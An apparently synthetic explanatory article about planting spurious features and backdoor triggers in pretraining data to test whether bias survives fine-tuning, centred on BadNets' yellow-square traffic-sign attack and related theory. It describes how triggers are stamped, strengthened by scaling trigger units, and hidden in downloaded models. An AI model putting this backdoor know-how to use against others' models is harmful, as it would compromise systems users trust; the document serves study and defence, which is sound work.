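# Planting spurious features in pretraining data to test whether bias survives fine-tuning

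## How a planted feature makes bias transfer measurable

To plant a spurious feature, researchers add a known, irrelevant feature to a model's pretraining data, fine-tune the model on data without that bias, and test whether it still relies on the feature. This matters in practice because many people build systems on models that someone else trained, on data they have never seen. Most of the experiments on images date from 2017 to 2023. Later experiments plant text in the training data of language models.

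*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes a researcher who wants to tell animals apart in photographs but has only a small set of labelled pictures. A neural network trained on those alone would make too many mistakes. So the researcher downloads a network that another group has already trained on a much larger collection and trains it further on the animal pictures. The larger collection might be ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million labelled photographs. The first round of training is called pretraining, and it produces the source model. The second round is called fine-tuning, and telling the animals apart is the target task. The whole procedure is called transfer learning. It saves data and computing time because much of what a network learns in the first round, such as how to detect edges, is useful for almost any picture.

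The network may also learn spurious correlations, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, define as patterns that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true labelling. Most ImageNet photographs of butterflies also show flowers, and most photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding the fish. A network that relies on the flowers will do well on similar photographs but badly on a butterfly against a brick wall. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it minimizes average error. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model trained this way will rely on an irrelevant feature over the real one if the irrelevant feature tracks the label closely and is easier to learn. When this reliance persists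 after the network is adapted to a new task, Salman and colleagues call it bias transfer.

### Why ordinary biases are hard to trace

Suppose the finished animal classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach, apparently because it relies on grass to identify cows. It may have learned that association from the upstream photographs, or from the researcher's own pictures if too many of them showed cows in fields. Or the architecture may make a broad patch of green easier to learn than the outline of a cow.

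The target data alone can strongly affect how much a fine-tuned network relies on a spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a set of composite images of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on a mismatched background. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions in which bird and background matched 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the networks did worst was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. Since all the networks had the same pretraining, the fall must come from the target data. For the same reason, this comparison can't show whether ImageNet pretraining added some reliance on backgrounds of its own.

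The evidence on architecture is mixed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way and found that convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, rely mostly on local shape. This contradicts an influential earlier claim that such networks inherently rely on texture. They also found that newer architectures and training methods can substantially reduce the reliance on local shape. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that, in networks that match images with text, the choice of pretraining data strongly influenced bias while architecture had no statistically significant effect. These findings need not conflict, because the first concerns visual cues and the second mostly concerns associations with social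 groups and pleasant or unpleasant things. Neither would show a researcher the source of a particular model's bias, such as a reliance on grass.

One could also collect many downloaded models and check whether the more biased ones give more biased results after adaptation. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 versions of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text network, in this way across 28 combinations of bias measure, task and social attribute, and found no consistent relationship. One reason is that a model's bias depends on which images are used to measure it. For example, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over the whole image set had the highest on pictures of guitars.

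Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came closer to a controlled experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo and T5, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and repeated the training with different random seeds to see how much chance contributed. Across 32 cognitive biases, the patterns of bias followed the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Itzhak and colleagues note that a cleaner design would pretrain one model on different corpora and then fine-tune every copy identically, but they reject it for language models as "costly and unrealistic". The design is practical for small image networks. Salman and colleagues could train one on ImageNet in about an hour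 on a single graphics processor.

### The protocol

The experiments with planted features follow that cleaner design, with the difference between the corpora cut down to a single feature.

1. Plant the feature. The researchers add it to the upstream data so that it goes together with one label or behaviour. Many of these experiments borrow from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker stamps a fixed pattern, the trigger, on random training images and relabels them all as one class. Salman and colleagues stamped a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dogs and left the labels alone, which should disturb the other correlations in the data less.
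2. Train two source models with the same architecture and settings. The planted model gets the altered data, and the control model gets the data without the planted feature.
3. Adapt both identically, with the same target data and the same layers open to change.
4. Test both on counterfactual inputs, which differ from ordinary test inputs in one feature only. The simplest case is the same photograph with and without the square.

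The two models now share the same architecture and target data. If the adapted planted model reacts more strongly to the square than the adapted control does, the square in the pretraining data caused the difference, unless it came from chance variation between training runs. Salman and colleagues repeated their trials five times to gauge that variation.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) used a less pure control in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They compared a network pretrained to classify faces by gender with three others pretrained to recognize hats, bangs and chubby faces. Those three may well carry some gender signal too, so the comparison is between networks with more and less gender bias.

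The control that planting gives can also make results less general. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, deliberately planted cues that are easy to separate from the rest of the image, such as small boxes, because networks tend to learn simple features first. This guarantees a strong bias to study, but a result about boxes may not carry over to something fainter. Salman and colleagues expect natural biases to be much subtler than yellow squares.

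### Frozen layers and two kinds of clean data

Step 3 involves several choices, including which layers to train. A neural network is a stack of layers. The earlier layers compute features, and the last layer turns those features into a label. In fixed-feature transfer, the researcher freezes every layer except the last, replaces the last layer with a new one sized for the new set of labels, and trains only that new layer. This amounts to fitting a linear classifier to the source model's features. In full fine-tuning, all the layers may change, so the features can change too.

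The target data need just as much care, because researchers use "clean" for two different kinds. Feature-free target data never contain the planted feature, so no animal in the researcher's collection has a yellow square on it. Balanced target data contain the feature equally often with every label, so cats, dogs and horses have squares at the same rate. Balanced data penalize a model that answers "dog" whenever it detects a square, because that answer is wrong for most images with squares. Feature-free data produce no such errors, and fine-tuning a simple linear model on them can leave its response to the square unchanged.

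Whether a researcher can get feature-free or balanced data depends on the feature. In *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of cigarette lighters, which often appear in photographs with a flame, while the other classes have none. Removing the pictures with flames easily produces feature-free data. Balanced data would require pictures of purses with flames, for example, so Xue and colleagues create an equivalent by blending images of lit lighters into those of the other classes. Blending is unnecessary for hair colour and gender, because both men and women can have blond or dark hair, and researchers only need to even out the numbers.

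The ambiguity has already caused some confusion. Lubana and colleagues use "clean" for data without the planted cue, and they describe the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, which retrains only the last layer, as using data known to lack the spurious feature. But Kirichenko and colleagues retrain on a small balanced set, with every combination of bird and background equally represented. So when Lubana and colleagues test last-layer retraining on cue-free images and get poor results, they are using data the method was not designed for.

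### Two correlations, upstream and downstream

A bias can be strong or weak in the pretraining data and, separately, in the fine-tuning data.

Upstream correlation strength covers both how often the planted feature appears and how well it predicts the label, and one can change without the other. If 10% of dog images have a yellow square and no other image does, the square is fairly rare but predicts "dog" perfectly. Raising the share to 50% makes the square more common but no more predictive. Salman and colleagues varied the frequency by changing the number of images with the planted feature.

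The fine-tuning correlation level is how strongly the same feature goes with the label in the target data. For gender, Wang and Russakovsky compute it as

level = N(women, attribute) / [N(women, attribute) + N(men, attribute)]

where N counts the images in each group that show the attribute. If 200 of 1,000 people with bags under their eyes are women, the level is 20%. With equal numbers of women and men in the whole set, a level of 50% means balanced data, and anything else means that gender helps to predict the attribute. In feature-free data the feature never varies, so it cannot correlate with any label.

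A finding about one of these quantities does not contradict a finding about the other, though it can appear to. Wang and Russakovsky report that modest changes to the fine-tuning data undo much of the inherited bias, whereas Salman and colleagues found that biases persisted. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement to the frozen layers in the earlier work. The frozen layers are probably part of the explanation, but Salman and colleagues still found some transfer with full fine-tuning. The target data also differed. Wang and Russakovsky's contained both women and men at every correlation level they tried, while most of Salman and colleagues' target sets lacked the yellow square.

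### Attack success rate

For a trigger that researchers can stamp on any picture, Salman and colleagues measure reliance with the attack success rate (ASR), a term from security research:

ASR = Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

Here x is a test image, y its correct label, C the classifier, and T the operation that adds the trigger. The bar means "given that". The ASR is the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong once the trigger is added.

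In an invented example, the planted model and the control model each classify 800 test photographs correctly after adaptation. The researcher then adds a yellow square to all of them. In the planted model, 200 answers flip from right to wrong, an attack success rate (ASR) of 200/800, or 25%. In the control model, 80 flip, which is 10%. The planted effect is the difference, 15 percentage points.

The control is not at zero because the square also covers part of the image. It may hide an ear or a beak, which can cause errors even in a network trained without yellow squares. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), putting a small yellow square on test images of American traffic signs reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network, with no trigger in its training data, from 90.0% to 82.0%. Attributing the full 25% in the example to pretraining would therefore include mistakes that any obstruction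 could cause. The subtraction assumes that the obstruction affects both models about equally, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture and target data.

Security researchers often use a stricter definition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the triggered image the label the attacker chose. This definition suits a model that keeps its original labels. After transfer to a new task, the chosen label may no longer exist (an aircraft classifier has no "dog" label), so it makes more sense to count every new mistake, and the control becomes essential.

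Two other measures are used where the ASR does not fit. For a feature such as gender, which cannot be added to a photograph, Wang and Russakovsky use the difference in false positive rates between groups, such as how much more often the model wrongly detects eye bags on women than on men. Lubana and colleagues use accuracy on counterfactual test sets. In these sets, they keep the cue, remove it, randomize it, or keep it but replace the underlying image with one from another class. High accuracy on the images with replaced content can only come from the cue.

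## Why clean fine-tuning data can leave a planted feature untouched

Fine-tuning on data that lacks a planted feature doesn't directly push a model to unlearn it. A short piece of algebra shows why for a linear model, and Salman and colleagues used it to motivate their experiments. The algebra applies only loosely to deep networks, so Salman's group and others tested the idea by planting squares and boxes.

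### The linear argument

Take a classifier that describes each input by a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results. The sum, w·x, is the score. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The logistic function σ turns the score into a probability. For one example with label y (1 or 0), the gradient of the usual logistic loss is

gradient = (σ(w·x) − y) x

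The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error on that example. Each training step therefore changes the weights by a multiple of the input:

w ← w − η (σ(w·x) − y) x

where η is the learning rate. After any number of steps, the weights equal the source weights plus some combination of the target inputs. The set of all such combinations is the span of the inputs. Now take a direction u at right angles to every target input, so that u·x = 0. No step can change w·u, so it keeps the value it had at the end of pretraining.

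The choice of loss doesn't change this result. Under squared loss, the bracket becomes w·x − y, and the step is still a multiple of x. Salman and colleagues assume fewer target examples than input dimensions, which guarantees that fine-tuning leaves some directions untouched. That assumption is unnecessary for a planted feature whose value is zero in every target input, because its weight stays the same no matter how many feature-free images are used.

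Suppose two numbers describe each animal. The first is the true feature, 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second is the strength of the trigger. Pretraining gives a linear model a weight of 1 on the true feature and 0.8 on the trigger. The fine-tuning data contain only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with labels 1 and −1 and squared loss. The model already fits both labels exactly, so fine-tuning changes nothing. A cat with a strong trigger, (−1, 2), then scores −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, and the model classifies it as a dog. A control model with no weight on the trigger gives the same cat a score of −1, which is correct.

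Logistic loss gives a different outcome because it keeps falling as scores grow, so the weight on the true feature keeps increasing. Once that weight passes 1.6, the model classifies the cat correctly, even though the trigger weight is still 0.8. This takes fewer than 60 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. The attack success rate can therefore change even when the trigger weight does not.

The argument fits a network's internal features better than raw pixels. A photograph without the square still has sky or grass in that corner, so its pixels are not orthogonal to the square. But the network may have an internal unit that outputs zero unless it detects a yellow square.

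### How the feature gets its weight

The same formula helps explain why pretraining gives a strongly correlated feature a large weight. Each example moves the weights along its own input, so when most examples share a feature, most of them update its weight.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed shortcut features with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel splits what a network learns into components. The error in each component shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, κ is the component's eigenvalue and t is training time. The paper models the training data as clusters of similar examples. In this model, components that line up with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

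An early start would matter little if the other features caught up, but in this model they don't. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the final weight on cluster k is

weight = π m / (V + π m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the distance of its centre from zero, and V the average variance within clusters. With m and V both equal to 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. If V is only 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91. The imbalance therefore depends on examples varying a good deal within each cluster, as photographs do.

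The proofs cover only linear networks, and the result about speed also assumes infinite width. Lim and colleagues checked the pattern in a ResNet-18, the convolutional network that Salman and colleagues used for most of their experiments. On Waterbirds and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, the labels suggested by the shortcut aligned with the leading components better than the true labels did. In a smaller network, enlarging a patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels strengthened the alignment. A vivid trigger may therefore be easy to learn even when few images contain it.

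*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends part of this to a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. It proves that an easier spurious feature delays learning of the true one. In its experiments, the network kept the spurious feature even after learning the true one.

### What happens when the feature appears in every class

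Xue and colleagues formalized the linear argument in 2023. Their inputs have one coordinate for the true feature, one for a spurious attribute such as a flame, and many for noise. They proved that if the attribute is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, its weight stays the same, no matter how many steps are taken (Proposition 4.2). The remedy is to mix the attribute into the other classes, which makes its weight go to zero (Theorem 4.3).

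In the cats and dogs example, if we add a cat and a dog with the trigger, (−1, 2) and (1, 2), to the target data, the planted model gives the cat 0.6 instead of −1 and the dog 2.6 instead of 1. Both scores are 1.6 too high. The two errors push the weight on the true feature in opposite directions and cancel out, but both push the trigger weight down until it reaches zero.

The published proof of the theorem has a gap. It assumes that every training image receives the same amount of flame. Because the flame is then constant, the model can offset the flame's weight by adjusting the fixed number it adds to every score, and gradient descent may stop with some weight still on the flame. A feature present in every image is therefore almost as hard to unlearn as one present in none. The theorem's conclusion holds for balanced data in which only some images have the feature.

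A feature inherited from pretraining can be hard to remove with limited data, even when it varies in the fine-tuning set. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analysed a simple network in which each feature's weight is the product of two trainable numbers. With enough data, and if training stops at the right time, fine-tuning finds every relevant feature and adds no irrelevant ones, but it may keep irrelevant ones from pretraining. In the limit they study, training in effect penalises each new feature but not an inherited one that keeps its sign.

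Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LEVI* that if a pretrained model relies on one spurious feature and the fine-tuning data contain another, the fine-tuned model will rely on both. Their example is a duck classifier that learns to rely on backgrounds during pretraining and on white feathers from the fine-tuning photographs. They also fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products. On test data that differed from the fine-tuning data, it did worse than both the pretrained model and a model trained from scratch. This result is consistent with their argument, but the comparison does not identify the features responsible.

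### Weight decay

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. A weight that receives no other updates is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) per step, where λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, about 61% of the weight remains after 1,000 steps. The trigger weight in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.49, and the cat's score drops to about −0.02, just low enough for the model to give the right answer.

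Weight decay in real fine-tuning is often much weaker. Salman and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.005 and a weight decay of 0.00005 for one of their experiments with photographs of cats and dogs, and the size of the data set implies about 100 steps. Even with momentum, which multiplies the effect of each step by about ten, decay alone would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.1%.

### Shared units and a new last layer

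A deep network may not have a unit that responds only to the trigger. If it does, the linear argument applies almost unchanged. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a study of how to remove backdoors, explains that units that are inactive on clean data get gradients close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes them. But *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that whether the trigger has separate units depends on details such as the learning rate and batch size. With some settings, clean images also activated the trigger's units.

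When units are shared, fine-tuning on clean images can change the response to the trigger, but the training objective does not specifically favor reducing that response. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked networks with four kinds of backdoor while fine-tuning them on all the available clean images, to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation. Fine-tuning still did not easily move the weights out of the region where the trigger worked.

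Transfer to a new task replaces the last layer, which held the learned link between the trigger and "dog". The representation, which is the output of the earlier layers, can still respond to the trigger. Whether this affects the new labels depends on how the units are arranged. The following cases are inferences from the equations, not experimental results.

Suppose the source network has one unit for the true feature and another for the trigger, a square. If the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the square, the trigger unit always outputs zero, so its weight in the new last layer stays at its small random starting value. The fine-tuned network still detects the square, but the square barely affects the answer.

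Now suppose a single unit computes the true feature plus 0.8 times the trigger, and the researcher freezes it. To classify ordinary cats and dogs, the new last layer learns a weight of 1 on this unit. The cat with the trigger again scores 0.6, so the bias has transferred in full even though the old last layer is gone.

Full fine-tuning weakens the effect in this example without removing it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning of a two-layer linear network changes the first layer's response only to directions in the span of the target inputs. The trigger lies outside that span, so the shared unit keeps its weight of 0.8 on the trigger, while its weight on the true feature can grow. If the new last layer starts at zero and the steps are very small, the weight on the true feature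 ends at about 1.27 and the last-layer weight at 0.79. The cat's score is now −1 + 0.79 × 0.8 × 2, or about 0.26. The answer is still wrong, but a weaker trigger would no longer cause a mistake.

To avoid losing useful features, Kumar and colleagues recommend training the new last layer first and then the whole network. In their experiments, this changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary full fine-tuning. The same method can also protect a planted feature. In the cat example, it would leave the score at 0.6, because the last layer would have removed all the error before the earlier layer began to train. The size of the difference is uncertain, since *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) found that the two methods distorted pretrained features by similar amounts. Small initial weights in the new layer can also leave the earlier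 layers relatively unchanged, which makes full fine-tuning behave more like fixed-feature transfer, according to *Optimal Representation Size* (2026).

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, give a more general account of what frozen features can express. They pretrained deep linear networks on one task and found that the features collapsed onto a single direction, that of the source weights. With those layers frozen, a new last layer can only scale that direction up or down. If the source and target weights differ by an angle θ, and the target's variance is 1, the expected error is

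error = sin²θ + (s² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

where n is the number of target examples and s² the noise in their labels. More data shrink the second term but not the first. For source weights of (1, 0.8) and a target that depends only on the true feature, sin²θ is 0.39. Adding a penalty on large last-layer weights only increases the error. This holds even though the inputs in the theory vary independently in every direction, including the trigger's. If the frozen layers have merged the trigger with the true feature, then, balanced data cannot fully separate them.

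Tahir and colleagues found that in full fine-tuning, the starting point stops mattering once the target examples outnumber the input dimensions. This result also requires inputs that vary in every direction. Data without the planted feature never vary along the trigger, so the starting point would still matter however many examples were used. Two-layer ReLU networks followed the same pattern as the theory for frozen features. A network trained on a thousand ImageNet classes must compute far more than one feature, so the merging is probably only partial there.

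### Tulips, flames and collars

Xue and colleagues ran a small test of their proposition by training a ResNet-18 to put tigers and tulips in one class and leopards and tractors in the other, then fine-tuning it on tigers and leopards alone. After 400 passes through the data, it still put about 80% of tulips in their original class, where guessing would give 50%. When they replaced half of some tiger and leopard pictures in the fine-tuning set with half a tulip, at the same rate in both classes, accuracy on tulips fell to chance. Accuracy on tractors, which never appeared in the fine-tuning pictures, stayed relatively high.

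Their larger test used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with adversarial training, which adds small distortions designed to fool the network. This network relied on flames to recognize cigarette lighters and on collars to recognize Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog. Xue and colleagues removed pictures likely to show the feature, sampled 200 images per class from the rest, and fine-tuned the whole network on these for five passes. They compared this with using equal numbers of pictures with and without the feature from the affected class, and with their own mixing method, which blended a picture of a lit lighter into about 40% of the training images at 10% strength. For collars the strength was 5%.

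| Fine-tuning data | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Gap | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 13.9% | 76.9% | 63.0 | 27.4% | 70.2% | 42.8 |
| Feature removed | 26.4% | 43.6% | 17.2 | 23.5% | 66.8% | 43.3 |
| Equal numbers | 23.3% | 45.1% | 21.8 | 32.7% | 41.0% | 8.3 |
| Feature mixed in | 30.3% | 61.2% | 30.9 | 38.2% | 72.0% | 33.8 |

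Read strictly, the linear argument implies that removing the flames should have left the network's reliance on them unchanged, but the gap fell from 63.0 to 17.2 points. Most of that drop came from worse performance on lighters with flames, and only 12.5 points came from better performance on lighters without them. Some flames also remained in the data. Xue and colleagues used a program to pick out 432 lighter pictures for removal and assumed that no other class contained flames, but ImageNet has classes for candles and matchsticks. Pictures of lit ones would have taught the network that a flame often means something other than a lighter, which could explain much of the drop.

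The collar gap stayed near 43 points, which seems to support the theory better, though Xue and colleagues removed only 24 pictures of ridgebacks with collars. Others probably remained and would have kept reinforcing the association.

Neither case is as clean as an experiment with a planted feature. Both lack a control model pretrained without the association, and a lighter with a flame may simply be easier to recognize. The accuracies were also measured on ImageNet's training images, which the network had already seen.

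The results for the mixing method depend on the measure. Mixing gave the highest accuracy on lighters without flames, the worst-performing group, at 30.3%. But its flame gap was 30.9 points, compared with 17.2 for fine-tuning without flames, because it preserved more of the accuracy on lighters with flames. A network can have a small gap by doing badly on both groups. Xue and colleagues also used a visualization tool to find the image feature whose absence best explained the network's mistakes on lighters. That feature still partly resembled a flame after fine-tuning without flames, but no longer did after mixing. This favours mixing, though it rests on a judgement by eye. Comparing the network's predictions on the same photograph before and after editing out the flame would have been more decisive.

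Mixing had a much larger effect on text. Xue and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to detect toxic comments after deleting every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people. The model then classified only 17.9% of non-toxic comments mentioning Black people correctly. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers from the three remaining groups raised this only to 18.2%, since those groups still included no non-toxic comments that mentioned Black people. Mixing the model's representations of toxic comments about Black people into those of other comments, including non-toxic ones, raised it to 62.8%.

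## A traffic-sign trigger carried from American to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues ran the first transfer experiment with a planted trigger in 2017, before most of this theory was developed. It was part of *BadNets*, a study of what a malicious supplier could hide in a neural network. They trained a network to misclassify American traffic signs that had a yellow sticker, then retrained it on Swedish signs without stickers. The sticker still caused mistakes, though far less often than before. Salman and colleagues later built on this design, varying how often the trigger appeared and which layers they froze.

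### From three American classes to five Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time. Its convolutional layers compute features by applying the same small filters across the whole photograph. A separate small network uses those features to mark regions that might contain a sign. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the layer before, then classify each region.

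The American data consisted of 8,612 photographs of stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues copied training images and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the lower part of each sign. They gave every copy a wrong label and added the copies to the training data. In one version, they labeled stop signs with a square as speed-limit signs. In another, they gave each sign with a square one of the two wrong labels at random. They repeated both versions with pictures of a bomb and a flower as triggers, making six planted networks in all. They don't specify which one they transferred, but it was probably the network with the yellow square and random labels, because they examined units inside a random-label network and looked at the same units again after the transfer.

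Before the transfer, the network trained with the yellow square and random labels classified 86.4% of ordinary American signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. Random guessing among three classes would get about a third right, so the network must still have been distinguishing the signs and using that information to give wrong labels. The planted behaviour therefore had two parts, detecting the square and switching the label, and transfer could preserve the first without the second.

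Because the Swedish signs came in five classes, Gu and colleagues gave the last layer five outputs instead of three. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on Swedish signs without squares, so the target data lacked the planted feature. Retraining three layers makes this setup slightly more flexible than fixed-feature transfer. They adapted a control network, pretrained on American signs without the trigger, in the same way.

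### A drop of 13.3 points against 2.5

On ordinary Swedish signs, the planted network scored 74.9% and the control 72.7%, so a user who tested the planted network on such signs would have had no reason to suspect it. Adding the yellow square lowered the planted network's score by 13.3 percentage points, to 61.6%, and the control's by 2.5 points, to 70.2%. The planted effect is the difference between these drops, 10.8 points.

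| Swedish signs | Control, no square | Control, square | Planted, no square | Planted, square | Planted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 69.5% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 62.4% | 14.0 |
| Mandatory | 55.3% | 50.5% | 69.0% | 46.7% | 17.5 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7% | 85.4% | 85.8% | 77.5% | 4.0 |
| Warning | 68.1% | 50.8% | 63.5% | 40.9% | 5.3 |
| Other | 59.3% | 56.9% | 61.4% | 44.2% | 14.8 |
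| Average | 72.7% | 70.2% | 74.9% | 61.6% | 10.8 |

The control matters most for warning signs, where much of the planted network's drop may not come from transfer. The planted network lost 22.6 points on these signs, its largest drop, but the control also lost 17.3 points, perhaps because the square hid part of the symbol.

The planted effect is positive in all five classes, so it is unlikely to be chance. Its size is less certain, because Gu and colleagues report only one network of each kind. On ordinary mandatory signs without the square, the planted network scored 13.7 points higher than the control. If two networks can differ that much without a trigger, the figures for single classes deserve little weight.

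The trigger had also lost most of its power. To compare it before and after the transfer, one can use the measure that *Fine-Pruning* applies to traffic signs, the share of clean accuracy that disappears when the trigger is present:

success = 1 − (accuracy with trigger / accuracy without trigger)

For the yellow square with random labels, this gives 98.5% on American signs, against 8.9% for the control. After transfer to Swedish signs, the figures are 17.8% and 3.4%, so the planted effect shrinks from about 90 percentage points to about 14.

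Another result from the same laboratory helps explain the loss. *Fine-Pruning* describes a rebuilt version of the American network, trained on 6,889 images and a triggered copy of each. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on clean American signs, without changing the task or replacing any layers, and the trigger's success rate fell only from 99.1% to 92.1%. Most of the loss in the Swedish experiment therefore probably came from discarding the fully connected layers, which had turned the detection of a square into a wrong label. This is only an inference, because the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the change of task.

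### Units that respond only to the square

Gu and colleagues also looked for the trigger inside the network. In an earlier test with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a few bright pixels in the corner, they had found first-layer filters dedicated to it. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network. They suggest this is partly because the signs, and therefore the squares, appear at many sizes and angles. The network may have built its detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour.

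The last convolutional layer contained units dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues compared each unit's average output on ordinary signs with its average output on signs with the trigger. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the other units. When the researchers repeated the measurement in the Swedish network, the same groups responded to the trigger on Swedish signs.

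This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the convolutional layers were frozen and the units had to compute exactly what they had computed before. The measurement does show that the units also responded to a square on a Swedish sign, and that ordinary Swedish signs did not activate them on average, so the detector had not become tied to the look of American signs. But it can't show that these units caused the mistakes.

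The linear argument implies that a trigger with its own separate units should barely affect the answer once the layers above them restart from small random weights, so it doesn't explain the 10.8 points. They probably come from many small random effects adding up. When a square appears, three groups of units become active at once and send a signal through thousands of connections that nothing in fine-tuning has corrected. The signal no longer pushes the network toward the switched label, but it can still change the answer when the decision is close.

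### Scaling up the trigger units

Gu and colleagues then tried to strengthen the attack. In the American network, they multiplied the input weights of the three groups of units by a factor k, which makes the units respond more strongly to the same square. For each value of k, they retrained the fully connected layers on Swedish signs.

| k | No square | Square | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
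| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

This is better evidence that the units matter, because Gu and colleagues changed them directly and the mistakes increased. It also fits the explanation based on random connections. Suppose a trigger unit outputs 0.5 when it detects a square, and its connection to the next layer has a random weight of 0.02. It contributes 0.01, which is unlikely to change any answer. If scaling raises its output to 10, it contributes 0.2. Fine-tuning on signs without squares doesn't correct either contribution.

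The scaling lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 74.9% to 68.3% at k = 20. If the units had been completely inactive on ordinary signs, making them more sensitive to the square should not have changed that accuracy. They were probably slightly active on some of these signs, or became so after the scaling, and the averages were too coarse to show it. Scaling may also have made the network more fragile in general. Gu and colleagues did not test a sticker of another colour on the scaled network or scale a random set of units in the control, either of which would have helped to rule this out.

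The abstract of *BadNets* reports a 25% drop in accuracy for the Swedish network. This matches the network with k = 20, whose accuracy on signs with the square was 25.1 points below the control's, but readers can easily mistake it for the result of ordinary transfer. Gu and colleagues say ordinary accuracy fell by 3%, but their own figures give a drop of 4.4 points relative to the control and 6.6 relative to the unscaled network.

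The scaling test also doesn't show that a more frequent trigger transfers more strongly. The factor k changes the strength of the trigger in the weights, while the number of squares and the wrong labels in the pretraining data stayed the same. An attacker with access to the weights can choose any k, but extra triggered images act only through training, and they change the weights less and less once the network has learned the planted labels. An accidental bias can be frequent or rare in a data set, but its units aren't multiplied by 20 after training.

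Gu and colleagues did vary the share of triggered images in their test with handwritten digits. The attack already worked well at 10%. As the share rose to 50%, the attack failed less often, but the network made more mistakes on ordinary digits. The researchers did not transfer these networks to another task, so the test can't show whether the share matters after adaptation.

### A security demonstration

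Many of the gaps in the experiment follow from its purpose. Gu and colleagues wanted to show that downloading a pretrained network is risky, and one working attack was enough to show that. They counted the attack as successful if the Swedish network did well on ordinary signs and badly on signs with the trigger. Much of the rest of the paper is about how an attacker could get such a network to users. For example, they examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular site for sharing networks, and found 22 entries without the checksum that would let a user detect tampering.

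They therefore had little reason to vary the conditions one at a time. They tested only one pair of tasks, and the two were closely related, since both involve photographs of road signs. They froze the convolutional layers because this was a common way to adapt a network. They did not try training those layers, and they did not add squares to the Swedish training signs to see whether balanced data would remove the effect. The experiment is also a limited guide to accidental bias because every planted square came with a false label, whereas a photograph of a butterfly on a flower is usually labelled correctly.

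### When the earlier layers can change

The frozen case is still relevant, because *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), a study of backdoors in pretrained image networks, describes fine-tuning as mainly training the new classifier, with the pretrained layers generally frozen or adjusted only slightly. But later experiments suggest that the trigger works less well when those layers can change.

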